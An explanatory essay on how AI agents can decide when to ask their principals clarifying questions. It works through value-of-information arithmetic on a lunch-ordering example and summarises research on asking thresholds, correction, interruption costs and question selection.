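### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

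Suppose that interrupting the manager reduces the payoff by 12. With the original payoffs and a reliable manager, the agent should ask when the chance of an allergy is between about 3% and 40%. It should ask when it is 90% sure that nobody has an allergy, but not when it is 50% sure. No confidence threshold can produce this pattern, because a threshold high enough to make the agent ask at 90% would also make it ask at 50%.

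It also isn't obvious what the agent should be confident about. At a 10% chance of an allergy, the agent should order the safe menu, even though it is 90% sure the precaution will prove unnecessary. If it had to be confident that it would choose the same menu with full knowledge, it would ask the manager no matter how busy they were.

Thresholds do better when all mistakes are equally bad, as in a guessing game. Suppose a right guess is worth R, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each question carries a penalty of c. Acting now is worth R times the agent's confidence. Even a question that revealed the right answer could add only R × (1 − confidence), so asking stops being worthwhile once confidence passes 1 − c/R. With a penalty of 0.05, that limit is 95% for a guess worth 1 and 99.5% for a guess worth 10. The threshold depends on both the stakes and the penalty, so somebody has to reset it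 for every kind of task. Raiffa and Schlaifer criticized a similar reliance on fixed thresholds among statisticians, who treated the numbers .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" while considering consequences in name only.

### Calculating the value with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure for agents based on language models. It needs a list of possible actions, the worth of each action in each state, a cost per question and a limit on the number of questions. It then runs as follows:

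1. Start a history that contains only the principal's instruction, and have the model give a probability to each possible state.
2. Generate a small set of candidate questions from the history.
3. Find the best action under the current belief and note its expected value.
4. For each candidate question, list the plausible replies and the probability of each.
5. For each reply, update the belief as if the principal had given it, and find the value of the best action under the new belief. Average these values over the replies.
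6. Subtract the value from step 3 and the cost of the question.
7. Take the question with the highest result. If the result is zero or less, stop asking. Otherwise put the question to the principal, add the real answer to the history, update the belief, and return to step 2 unless the limit has been reached.
8. Carry out the action that is best under the final belief.

In the lunch example, with a 10% chance of an allergy and subtracting 5 for asking, the question about allergies has a net value of 18 − 5 = 13. Asking whether the lunch is in the large meeting room has a net value of −5, because the answer affects neither menu. The agent asks about allergies and learns there are none. No remaining question could change the order, so it stops asking and orders the standard menu.

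The model supplies the probabilities. To predict replies, it estimates how the principal would answer if each state were true. In an animal-guessing game, for instance, it receives a question and a list of animals and marks each one "yes", "no" or "maybe". To update its belief, it estimates the probabilities again from the history with the imagined question and answer added. Dong and colleagues restrict the agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which keeps the number of possible replies small.

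The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. In the first, the agent guessed which of 100 animals the user had in mind, and a right guess was worth 1. In the second, it chose among 15 diagnoses using real conversations between doctors and patients, and a right choice was worth 10. In the third, it saw which flights a user had chosen in five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new flights that user would prefer. In the fourth, it handled requests on a shopping site after the researchers had removed details from them, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

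The competing agents either never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves whether they needed to ask, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues tried several values for the fixed number and the threshold, and compared their method with the best-performing setting of each. The comparison is demanding because someone deploying an agent wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

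A confidence threshold can make an agent ask too many questions or too few, as two examples show. In the animal game, the new method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence, because the best remaining question was worth no more than the 0.05 penalty for asking it. An agent with a 90% threshold asked seventeen questions before making the same guess. In the medical case, the threshold agent reached 90% confidence after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The best next question was still worth 0.70, so the new method continued to the thirteenth question and diagnosed constipation.

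The next table shows Gemini's results on the animal and medical tasks as the penalty for each question rises. The scores combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, so a perfect score before penalties would be 20.

| Cost per question | Best competing method | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
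| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. Their scores show five shortfalls, which supports a slightly weaker claim. Two are in the bottom rows of this table. The other three are small: 14.14 against 14.40 for GPT-4.1 on the combined games at a cost of 0.01, and gaps of 0.02 and 0.01 on the shopping task at a cost of 0.05. In most conditions, the method still did about as well as the best hand-tuned setting, without anyone having to search for that setting.

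In the bottom row, the agent did slightly worse than one that never asks. This matters because an agent that asks only when it expects to gain should do at least as well on average, so this one probably overestimated how much its questions would help. In the animal game, raising the penalty per question from 0.01 to 0.05 also reduced the number GPT-4.1 asked only from 11.8 to 11.5. On the flight task, the same increase nearly halved the number, from 1.5 to 0.8.

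### Acting first and accepting correction

The agent in that procedure must either ask or commit itself. Principals also correct mistakes without being asked, which gives the agent a third way to learn. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this in a system called REVOIR. It compares two quantities:

value of asking = expected value of acting on the answer − cost of the question and the answer

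value of acting = expected value of the action + chance of a correction × (expected value of acting again − cost of the correction)

REVOIR asks only if asking has the higher value.

Suppose the caterer accepts changes until ten o'clock, each question to the manager or correction by the manager lowers the value of the outcome by 5, and the chance of an allergy is again 10%. Asking is worth 98 − 5 = 93. The agent could instead order the standard menu and send the order to the manager. If the manager catches every problem in time, this is worth 97.5, because only one order in ten needs a correction. In that case, the agent should order the standard menu without asking first, although it would not choose that menu at these odds if the order were final.

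The value of ordering the standard menu first depends on how often the manager catches a bad order. If the manager catches a share r of the bad orders, ordering first is worth 60 + 37.5r, which beats asking only when r is above 88%. Tang and colleagues' participants left out the correcting fact 43% of the time. A manager who did so as often would catch at most 57% of the bad orders, and ordering first would then be worth about 81, barely more than ordering the safe menu without asking.

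With a manager like that, the agent does better starting with the safe menu than with the standard one. If the manager corrects half of the unsuitable orders, starting with the standard menu is worth about 79. Starting with the safe menu, and letting the manager upgrade it when nobody has an allergy, is worth about 87. Asking is better than either, at 93, provided the manager answers correctly, which is probably more likely when the question mentions allergies.

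REVOIR represents its belief as a handful of possible intentions, each written in ordinary language and given a weight. The model proposes them and scores how well each fits the conversation. For every candidate question, it predicts the user's answer under each intention, updates the weights, writes the response it would then give, and scores that response. The question-answering tests penalized messages only past a word limit, and the penalty grew with length.

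Those tests used questions whose answers depend on what the user means. One example was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. In one version of the tests, the conversation ended with the agent's answer. In the other, a simulated user could reject the answer and clarify the question.

With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked 1.9 to 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final and 1.0 to 2.7 when the user could correct it, depending on the word limit. The total of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven word limits, but rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the tightest. The total rose from 3.8 to 5.1 for an agent using ReAct, a common method in which the model writes out some reasoning before each action. It rose from 3.9 to 11.9 for an agent that asked until its uncertainty was low enough, because that agent's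 rule could not account for corrections the user would make anyway.

REVOIR's advantage here was mostly that it required less effort from the user. When users could correct the agent, REVOIR's answers scored between 0.56 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ReAct's scored 0.57.

On household tasks the gain in quality was much larger. The agent had to prepare breakfast in a simulated home for a user with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. It asked all its questions before starting, and the user couldn't correct it afterwards. The table gives the percentage of preferences satisfied with Llama-3.1-70B. "Known users" are those whose preferences appeared in the fine-tuned policy's training data or in the examples given to REVOIR.

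| Method | Known users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 36.1 | 36.8 | about 2 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 44.1 | 42.9 | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1 | 50.8 | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | about 2 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, which satisfied roughly 44%. The figure for new users is more informative, because for known users the examples included the user's own profile. Even without examples, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned policy by about 7 points.

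Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for asking a question close to zero on this task, so when REVOIR stopped after about two questions, it was because it estimated that another would not improve the breakfast. Yet an agent given all the preferences did considerably better. One likely reason is that REVOIR evaluates only one question at a time, so it can miss questions that help only in combination.

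Longer reasoning does not seem to be enough for a model to work all this out for itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort on the ambiguous questions. It asked less as effort increased, and hardly at all above the "low" setting. Its answers improved only a little, and not at every step. The researchers explain that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether it needs to know more. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, though Claude Haiku 4.5 asked very few questions under any method.

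Given room to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got around the ambiguity in the question about Santa by listing the actors from four different productions. Answers of this sort outscored every method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise length. An agent can often cover several readings in a written answer, but it usually has to pick one when it transfers money or deletes a file.

### Where the numbers can go wrong

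In both systems the probabilities come from the model, and a wrong probability can keep the agent from asking the question that would have corrected it. Suppose the real chance of an allergy is 10% but the agent puts it at 1%. It values the question at 3.8, less than the 5 it deducts for asking, so it orders the standard menu. That order is really worth 60, and asking would have been worth 93. An agent that put the chance at 80% wouldn't ask either, but it would order the safe menu, which is worth only 13 less than asking. Dong and colleagues checked their models' probabilities against the outcomes and found them reasonable for animals and less accurate for diagnoses.

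The rule for deciding when to ask was of little use unless the model also had a good way of tracking what it didn't know. REVOIR's scores on the household tasks come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the user avoids dairy. Another version uses the same rule but gives weights to complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct.

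Asking a language model to revise its probabilities also weakens the guarantee that information never has negative value and that irrelevant answers have zero value. The proof requires that the updated beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal the agent's original belief. A language model's revisions may not meet this requirement. Suppose it lowers the chance of an allergy from 10% to 3% whichever hypothetical answer it is given to the question about the meeting room. The standard menu now appears to be worth 88, so a pointless question seems to be worth 8.

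Setting the payoffs is also difficult. Dong and colleagues fixed them in advance, at 1 for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis. A manager ordering lunch won't supply such figures, so the agent has to estimate them, as REVOIR does when it scores its own draft answers.

The agent doesn't need all of them. At a 10% chance of an allergy, the exact harm hardly matters, as the example with −3,000 showed. The value of the question depends mainly on how much worse the safe menu is. If that menu is worth 95 instead of 80, the value of the question drops from 18 to 4.5. But the manager may be the only one who knows how much the team would mind the plainer food.

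If the agent simulates answers that are more reliable than the real ones, asking can leave it worse off. Take the manager who forgets half of all allergies, and suppose the agent simulates one who never forgets. When the chance of an allergy is 10%, the agent values the question at 18 and asks. It usually hears "no", believes it, and orders the standard menu. Asking and then acting on the answer is worth 79 on average, before counting the interruption, while ordering the safe menu without asking is worth 80.

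Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder mismatch. Their simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's model of the user didn't account for. REVOIR still gave the most correct answers when its answer was final, and the same pattern held with Llama-3.1-8B when the user brushed off far more questions. But a brush-off leaves the agent no worse informed, whereas a confident wrong answer can lead it to abandon a safe choice.

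REVOIR estimates corrections even more crudely. It sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the weight of its most likely interpretation, whatever answer it is about to give. This assumes, in effect, that the user notices every error. In a check with nine human annotators, people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, in several cases because the answer looked satisfactory even though it conflicted with the question's intended meaning. Real users would probably leave more errors uncorrected than the simulated ones did.

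In the question-answering tests, a wrong first answer also did little harm beyond the time spent reading and correcting it. Many actions do more harm than that even when the principal spots the mistake, and some can't be undone. An irreversible action has no chance of a useful correction, so acting first is worth only as much as the action itself. The standard menu is then worth 60 again, and the agent should ask at a cost of 5. So before it relies on correction, the agent needs to know whether the caterer accepts changes and until when. It can usually find this out without asking the manager.

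## What an interruption costs and when to make it

In the lunch examples, asking the manager lowered the payoff by 5 or 12. Each figure combines the time the manager needs to read and answer the question and get back to interrupted work, any delay to the order, and the trust and attention lost when questions are frequent.

Trivial questions can make an agent's later questions less useful, because a distracted person answers carelessly. A manager who has spent the morning on trivial questions may not remember an allergy when the agent asks about it.

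Delay matters only if the result comes too late. Waiting is almost no burden to a program, but if the caterer stops taking orders at ten and the manager is in a meeting until eleven, a program that waits for the manager's answer will be too late to order lunch.

### Getting back to work

Answering a short question may take seconds, but returning to the interrupted work can take much longer. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) recorded how 27 Microsoft employees used their computers over two weeks. After an email alert, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes on the email and anything else they opened before returning to a program they had left. Those who had switched to the email at once then needed another sixteen and a half minutes to get properly back into their work. For chat messages, the figures were eight and eleven minutes.

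A typical interruption is probably shorter than the sixteen-and-a-half-minute average. The standard deviation was 27 minutes, so some very long absences pulled the average up. People also used the break to do other things, and since nobody assigned the alerts at random, we can't tell from the study how much of the time the alerts themselves caused.

A controlled experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager answering three sets of twelve emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Some questions were about their work, such as how many employees were in the department that day, while others were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs 240 people would need.

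People finished the emails in 22.8 minutes when nobody interrupted them. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, they took 20.3 minutes when interrupted with related questions and 20.6 with unrelated ones. Their emails were slightly shorter but contained no more mistakes. However, they rated their stress at 9.5 with related questions and 9.1 with unrelated ones on a 20-point scale, up from 6.9 without interruptions, and reported more frustration, time pressure and effort.

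Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. They couldn't tell whether people would get used to this or become more strained, because each set took only about 20 minutes. (The paper doesn't contain the often-quoted figure of 23 minutes to return to a task.)

These interruptions were much like an agent's questions about situational facts, and an agent that counted only working time would have rated them as beneficial. Related questions also saved no time compared with unrelated ones, so a question isn't necessarily a minor disruption just because it concerns the principal's current work.

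Other studies have found different effects on speed. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, summarise earlier findings that interruptions typically slow people down, increase errors and worsen mood. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, reports that research has found both harms and benefits, depending on which aspect of the interruption the experimenter varies, such as its timing.

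### Choosing a better moment

In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. From these marks, they predicted that the best time to interrupt was between two clearly recognised steps and the worst was in the middle of a step. For someone editing a document, for example, a good moment was just after correcting a spelling mistake, and a bad one was while typing the correction.

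Sixteen people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. They did each kind of task four times, once without interruption and once each with an interruption at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad moment and a random moment. Each interruption was a news paragraph that filled the screen until they chose a headline for it.

Annoyance was 56% higher and frustration 49% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones. (The paper's introduction calls the 56% a reduction from bad to good, which would be a larger effect.) People also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at a good moment. This is some evidence that timing affects trust, although one session can't show what happens over months.

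Interrupting people at a random moment was significantly worse than interrupting them at a good one on only one measure, time pressure. Timing had no significant effect on how long people took to finish their task or to reopen its window after the interruption, but the log recorded only whole seconds. With sixteen participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

People also get to a good stopping point before they switch tasks, if they can. In the field study, those who didn't switch to an email at once completed more paragraphs a minute between the alert and the switch (1.17) than before the alert (0.78). A manager can finish a sentence first if the agent's question stays in the corner of the screen instead of filling it.

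An agent usually knows little about what its principal is doing, but even a crude sign can help it decide when to interrupt. LookOut, an experimental Microsoft assistant, offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. Its developers recorded how long people read a message before opening their calendar and found that people took more time over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut then waited about that long before offering help.

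### Acting, asking or leaving the matter alone

LookOut also had to decide whether to offer help at all, using a rule described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The program estimates the probability p that the user wants to schedule something from the text of an email. It can then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Each option has one value if the user wants help and another if not, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value.

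The following values are invented for illustration, on the 0-to-1 scale that Horvitz uses.

| Option | User wants an appointment | User does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create it | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

With these values, the program should do nothing when p is below 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and create the appointment above 78%. The lunch order also had a middle range where asking was best, with a different action on each side.

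The range of p in which the program should ask depends on how busy the user is. If the user is concentrating on something else, so that asking is worth 0.1 less in both columns, the range narrows to between 44% and 67%. If asking is worth 0.2 less, the program should never ask, and should create the appointment when p is above 56% and otherwise do nothing. A busier principal should therefore get fewer questions, but the program will then act on a guess in some of the cases where it would have asked, and do nothing in the others.

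Horvitz let users set either the values or the two thresholds. LookOut also limited the damage from a badly judged question. An ignored question disappeared after a while, though it stayed longer when the user was more likely to want the help. That suits an optional service, but an agent can't drop a question about allergies so easily, because it still has to order something.

### Why a question loses value as work proceeds

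Waiting for a better moment spares the principal, but the answer may be worth less by then. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose an upper limit on what remains. If V(0) is the value of information at the start, and C(t) is the share of the work already committed at time t, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

A question worth 18 at the start is worth at most 7.2 once the agent has committed 60% of the work.

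The limit assumes that the agent can't undo what it has committed. If redoing the work costs only 4, the answer could still be worth at least 14. Gulati and colleagues define commitment as the share of actions so far that depend on the missing information, which, taken literally, can reach 100% after a single action. The limit makes more sense if C(t) is the share of the outcome that the agent can no longer change. An agent may compare menus for an hour without committing to any part of the lunch, then commit to all of it by placing the order.

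The researchers expected some kinds of information to lose value faster than others as a task progressed. A goal affects almost every later step. In one task, the user wanted spreadsheet-ready data, meaning CSV, but the models produced JSON. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built steps around JSON and had to discard three to five actions when they learned the right format. A missing input, such as which table holds the customer records, affects fewer steps, and an agent can often find it by exploring.

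To measure this, Gulati and colleagues prevented agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information themselves. They used 84 tasks whose instructions had details removed, drawn from MCP-Atlas (short jobs using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (real code repairs). For each model and task, they measured the average number of actions in a run with complete instructions. They then gave the agent the missing information after it had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions, in a message that began with something like "By the way". In other runs, the agent had the information from the start or never got it.

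The table shows pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Each "pair" is one task run with one model.

| Missing information | Pairs | Never supplied | From the start | At 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
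| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying a missing goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as clarifying it at the start, but by 30% most of that benefit was gone. Clarifying missing inputs seemed to retain some benefit until about halfway through.

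The samples are small. For goals on MCP-Atlas, the number of successful pairs falls from 14 to 9 between 10% and 30%, and all later changes amount to two pairs. For inputs, getting the information at the halfway point rather than never adds about one successful pair in 28. The scores above those for complete instructions are probably noise too, though a separate message may also be harder to overlook than a detail in a long prompt.

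On SWE-Bench Pro, late information helped, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. Supplying a missing constraint at 90% gave 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it, and late goals and inputs also helped. This may be because an agent can usually go back and edit code.

An allergy would count as a constraint, and only SWE-Bench Pro provides useful evidence about constraints. On MCP-Atlas, agents solved 12% of the constraint tasks with or without the constraint, and on TheAgentCompany they solved none. An agent would do better to ask about a constraint early, but if the work can still change, to ask late rather than not at all.

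Late answers also waste work. One measure of this is the share of actions taken before the answer that never appear in a run where the agent is fully informed from the start. On TheAgentCompany, this share rose from 0% when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it came 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, since some of the extra actions were exploration that helped the agent.

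### When models ask if left to themselves

In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks with missing details, and the prompt warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, and the first came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

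The researchers say that GPT-5.2 over-asks, which seems harsh, since every task had something missing and the model asked in only about half of them. They also conclude that no model asked at the best time. But the evidence that an agent has to ask about goals early comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, supplying the goal made no measurable difference at any point.

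The late questions are still a bad sign, because a model that first asks halfway through has probably done a lot of work based on a guess. But asking more often or slightly earlier didn't lead to success here. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11%, a difference that could come from the quality of their questions or their general ability at the tasks.

### Telling the agent how busy the principal is

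A principal can influence how often an agent asks by describing their situation. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 MCP-Atlas tasks with missing details, running each task three times. They added one of three notes to the prompt. In the first, the user was a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, and the agent was told not to guess. In the second, the user was doing other work but was available. In the third, the user was a busy executive, and the agent was told to make reasonable assumptions about minor details and interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

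The score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met. Without any questions it was 39.3%.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked the supervisor more than twice as many questions as the executive, but the extra questions helped less and less. With no description, it asked 62 more questions than it asked the executive and gained 6.6 points. With the supervisor, it asked another 80 and gained only 2.3 more points.

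The agent also took some account of the stakes. It asked about once per run when the missing detail was essential and the supervisor was waiting, but only 0.22 times per run when agents could usually manage without the detail and the user was the executive.

So the model responded to notes that described the burden of an interruption, but those notes also gave it instructions, such as "Do not guess" and to assume the minor details. The experiment can't separate following these instructions from weighing the burden of a question against its value. A cleaner test would tell the model only how long an interruption would take and let it decide when to ask. The distinction may not matter much to a principal who just wants fewer questions.

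### Grouping questions and working while they wait

If each question takes a minute to answer and each interruption takes five minutes to recover from, three questions take 18 minutes when asked separately and 8 when asked together. But grouping makes the first question wait for the others, which *Calm Agent* (2026) notes can delay urgent decisions. It suggests making questions that can wait available without an alert and using stronger signals for those that can't. The lunch agent could put a question about napkins in a list for the manager's next break, but it should ask about allergies before the caterer's deadline.

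An agent loses much less by waiting if it has other work to do. Suppose the manager is in a meeting, so that asking now costs 12 and asking afterwards costs 5. Asking now is worth 18 − 12 = 6. If the agent carries on with a guess and has committed 60% of the work by the end of the meeting, asking then is worth at most 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, so it should have interrupted. If it instead spends the meeting on steps that don't depend on the answer, such as confirming the address, nothing is committed and asking afterwards is still worth 18 − 5 = 13.

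An agent that keeps searching can also withdraw its question if it finds the answer first, as in the model of Wang and colleagues. If an invitation reply mentions a nut allergy, the manager never has to deal with the question. But a long search leaves the agent less time for its other work.

Some recent systems support parts of this, though they offer designs rather than evidence of how much time they save:

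- *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) gives a robot one tool that asks a person and waits for the reply, and another that reports something and carries on.
- *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice assistant that keeps talking to the user while tasks run in the background. Where the background agent supports it, each request for information stays attached to its task, so the reply reaches the right one.
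- *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a research agent that saves its work before asking, so that an answer can't refer to something that doesn't exist. If the available choices change, it treats them as a new offer. If nobody is there to answer, it can stop spending money instead of waiting forever.

The saved work and the changing choices matter because an answer can arrive long after the question. If the manager replies "the second one" an hour later, after the caterer has removed a menu from the list, the agent could order the wrong lunch with the manager's apparent approval.

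### Remembering how a principal wants to be asked

Some people would rather answer five short questions as they come up, and others want one list at the end of the day. An agent that works for the same person for months could learn which they prefer. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether current agents learn such preferences, using four simulated users based on anonymised television characters. Each user had preferences on 14 aspects of an agent's behaviour, including how it asks for information and when it acts alone, and these preferences could differ between work and personal life. Over 99 sessions covering four months, the users never stated their preferences but reacted when the agent violated one.

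Choosing at random would match a user's preference 45.2% of the time. Agents with no memory of the earlier sessions matched it 49.6% of the time, and agents that kept a file of notes and read all of it each time matched it 59.2% of the time. Three systems that searched a larger store for relevant entries did no better than the agents with no memory.

The search-based systems failed mainly because they looked for entries similar to the current request, which returned what had happened in earlier tasks rather than how the user had wanted the agent to behave. In one case, a user had objected to an unrequested reminder. Every system had stored the objection, but only the notes file showed it to the agent when it next had to decide whether to send one. In a sample of the agents' inputs, a relevant preference appeared in 54% of cases with the notes file and in 2% with the other systems.

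The notes file caused a different error, in which agents often applied a preference in the wrong setting. For example, they handled one topic at a time at work because the user had wanted that for personal matters. When a user's work and personal preferences differed, these agents got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory.

When the researchers told the agents the preference, the agents chose the right setting at least 96% of the time. It may therefore be better for a principal to write "at work, save routine questions for noon" than to wait for the agent to learn this preference. But choosing the right setting didn't always change what the agent did. When a user wanted it to gather information through a series of questions or in a structured way, it often asked too little and filled in the missing facts itself.

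## Choosing which question to ask

Even a principal who welcomes questions will answer only a few, so the agent has to choose them well. Machine-learning researchers have long studied a similar choice, in what they call active learning. An active learner selects which examples from an unlabelled pool people should label, whereas an ordinary classifier learns from examples that are already labelled. The aim is to learn as much from a few hundred labels as from several thousand chosen at random.

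### Uncertainty, disagreement and information gain

The simplest method, uncertainty sampling, requests the label that the model predicts with the least confidence. If a spam filter gives one email a 51% chance of being spam and another a 98% chance, the method requests a label for the first. Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and requests a label for the example on which their predictions differ most.

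The two methods can treat an email differently if it stays hard to classify no matter how much the filter learns, such as a newsletter that half its readers would call spam. Uncertainty sampling keeps selecting such emails for labeling. If every model on the committee puts the chance of spam at 50%, their predictions match, so the committee method selects a different email.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, expresses the committee's idea as a formula. If y is the unknown label of an example x, and θ stands for the unknown parameters of the right model, the score of x is

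H(y | x) − E_θ[H(y | x, θ)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the label. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the right model. PROUR measures disagreement with the same subtraction, but uses interpretations of a request instead of models.

The BALD score is one case of expected information gain. For a question q and a belief b, which becomes b_y after the answer y, the gain is

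EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y p(y) H(b_y)

Expected information gain resembles the value of information, except that it measures the fall in entropy instead of the improvement in the best action. When the true state determines the answer, the gain equals the entropy of the answer, so a yes/no question gains at most 1 bit, and reaches that maximum only if "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

Suppose the principal is thinking of one of 100 equally likely animals. Six yes/no answers can form only 2⁶ = 64 sequences, too few to tell 100 animals apart, while seven can form 128. An agent therefore needs at least seven questions to be sure of identifying the animal, and seven are enough if each question splits the remaining animals about evenly. The split doesn't have to be exact. A question that fits 30 of the 100 animals gains 0.88 bits of information, while "Is it an alpaca?" gains only 0.08 bits.

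### When the most informative question is useless

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to choosing questions by information gain. An agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly predicting a hidden coin flip and nothing otherwise. A second hidden variable takes one of K values with equal probability and has no effect on the reward. Learning the coin flip gains 1 bit and raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. Learning the second variable gains log₂ K bits (3 bits when K = 8) but leaves the expected reward at 0.5. An agent that maximizes information gain would therefore ask the useless question whenever K is above 2.

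In an everyday example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller about a deadline can help it choose, but asking which airlines they like can't, even though the answer may reveal a lot about them.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two measures for choosing which questions an agent should practise asking during training. Choosing by the estimated effect on the outcome gave a higher average score than choosing by information gain in all six test settings. Compared with unguided practice, choosing by information gain did better in four settings but lowered success by 3.3 points on airline tasks and 2.0 points on telecom tasks. The researchers suggest that the informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the work. The full method's scores on these tasks varied by about two points between training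 runs, so part of these losses may be noise.

An agent can avoid the counterexample by measuring only how much an answer reveals about the best action. The irrelevant variable then scores 0. But this measure, like PROUR's, doesn't account for the stakes.

### Looking more than one question ahead

An agent that values questions one at a time can overlook some that matter. Suppose the right action depends on whether two hidden coins match. The agent would know the right action if it learned how both coins landed. But learning about only one leaves it with an even chance of choosing correctly, so an agent that considers only its next question has no reason to ask about either.

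Choosing questions by how much their answers reveal about the best action doesn't help, because learning how one coin landed gives 0 bits about whether the two match. Choosing them by how much their answers reveal about everything hidden would work, since each coin carries 1 bit, but that measure fails on Huang and colleagues' example.

Office decisions rarely depend on a match but often require two conditions to hold. Say the manager wants to take a client and a director to a restaurant that doesn't refund bookings. The booking is worth 100 if both can come and −150 if either can't, and eating in the office is worth 0. Each guest has an independent 50% chance of being free.

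With only a 25% chance that both are free, booking is worth −87.5. Learning that the client is free raises that chance to 50%, but booking is still worth −25. The agent would therefore choose the office whatever it learned about the client alone or the director alone, so either question on its own is worth 0. Asking about both is worth 25, because the agent can then make the booking a quarter of the time. If each question reduces the payoff by 5, and the agent asks about the director only when the client is free, asking reduces the payoff by 7.5 on average, which leaves a net gain of 17.5.

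The animal game has the same problem on a larger scale. If a right guess earns 1 point and all 100 animals are equally likely, guessing immediately earns 0.01 points on average. Any yes/no question that could rule something out raises that average to 0.02, so "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it an alpaca?" have the same value, 0.01. If each question subtracts 0.05 points, an agent looking one question ahead should guess at once, even though seven good questions would subtract 0.35 and make it certain of winning.

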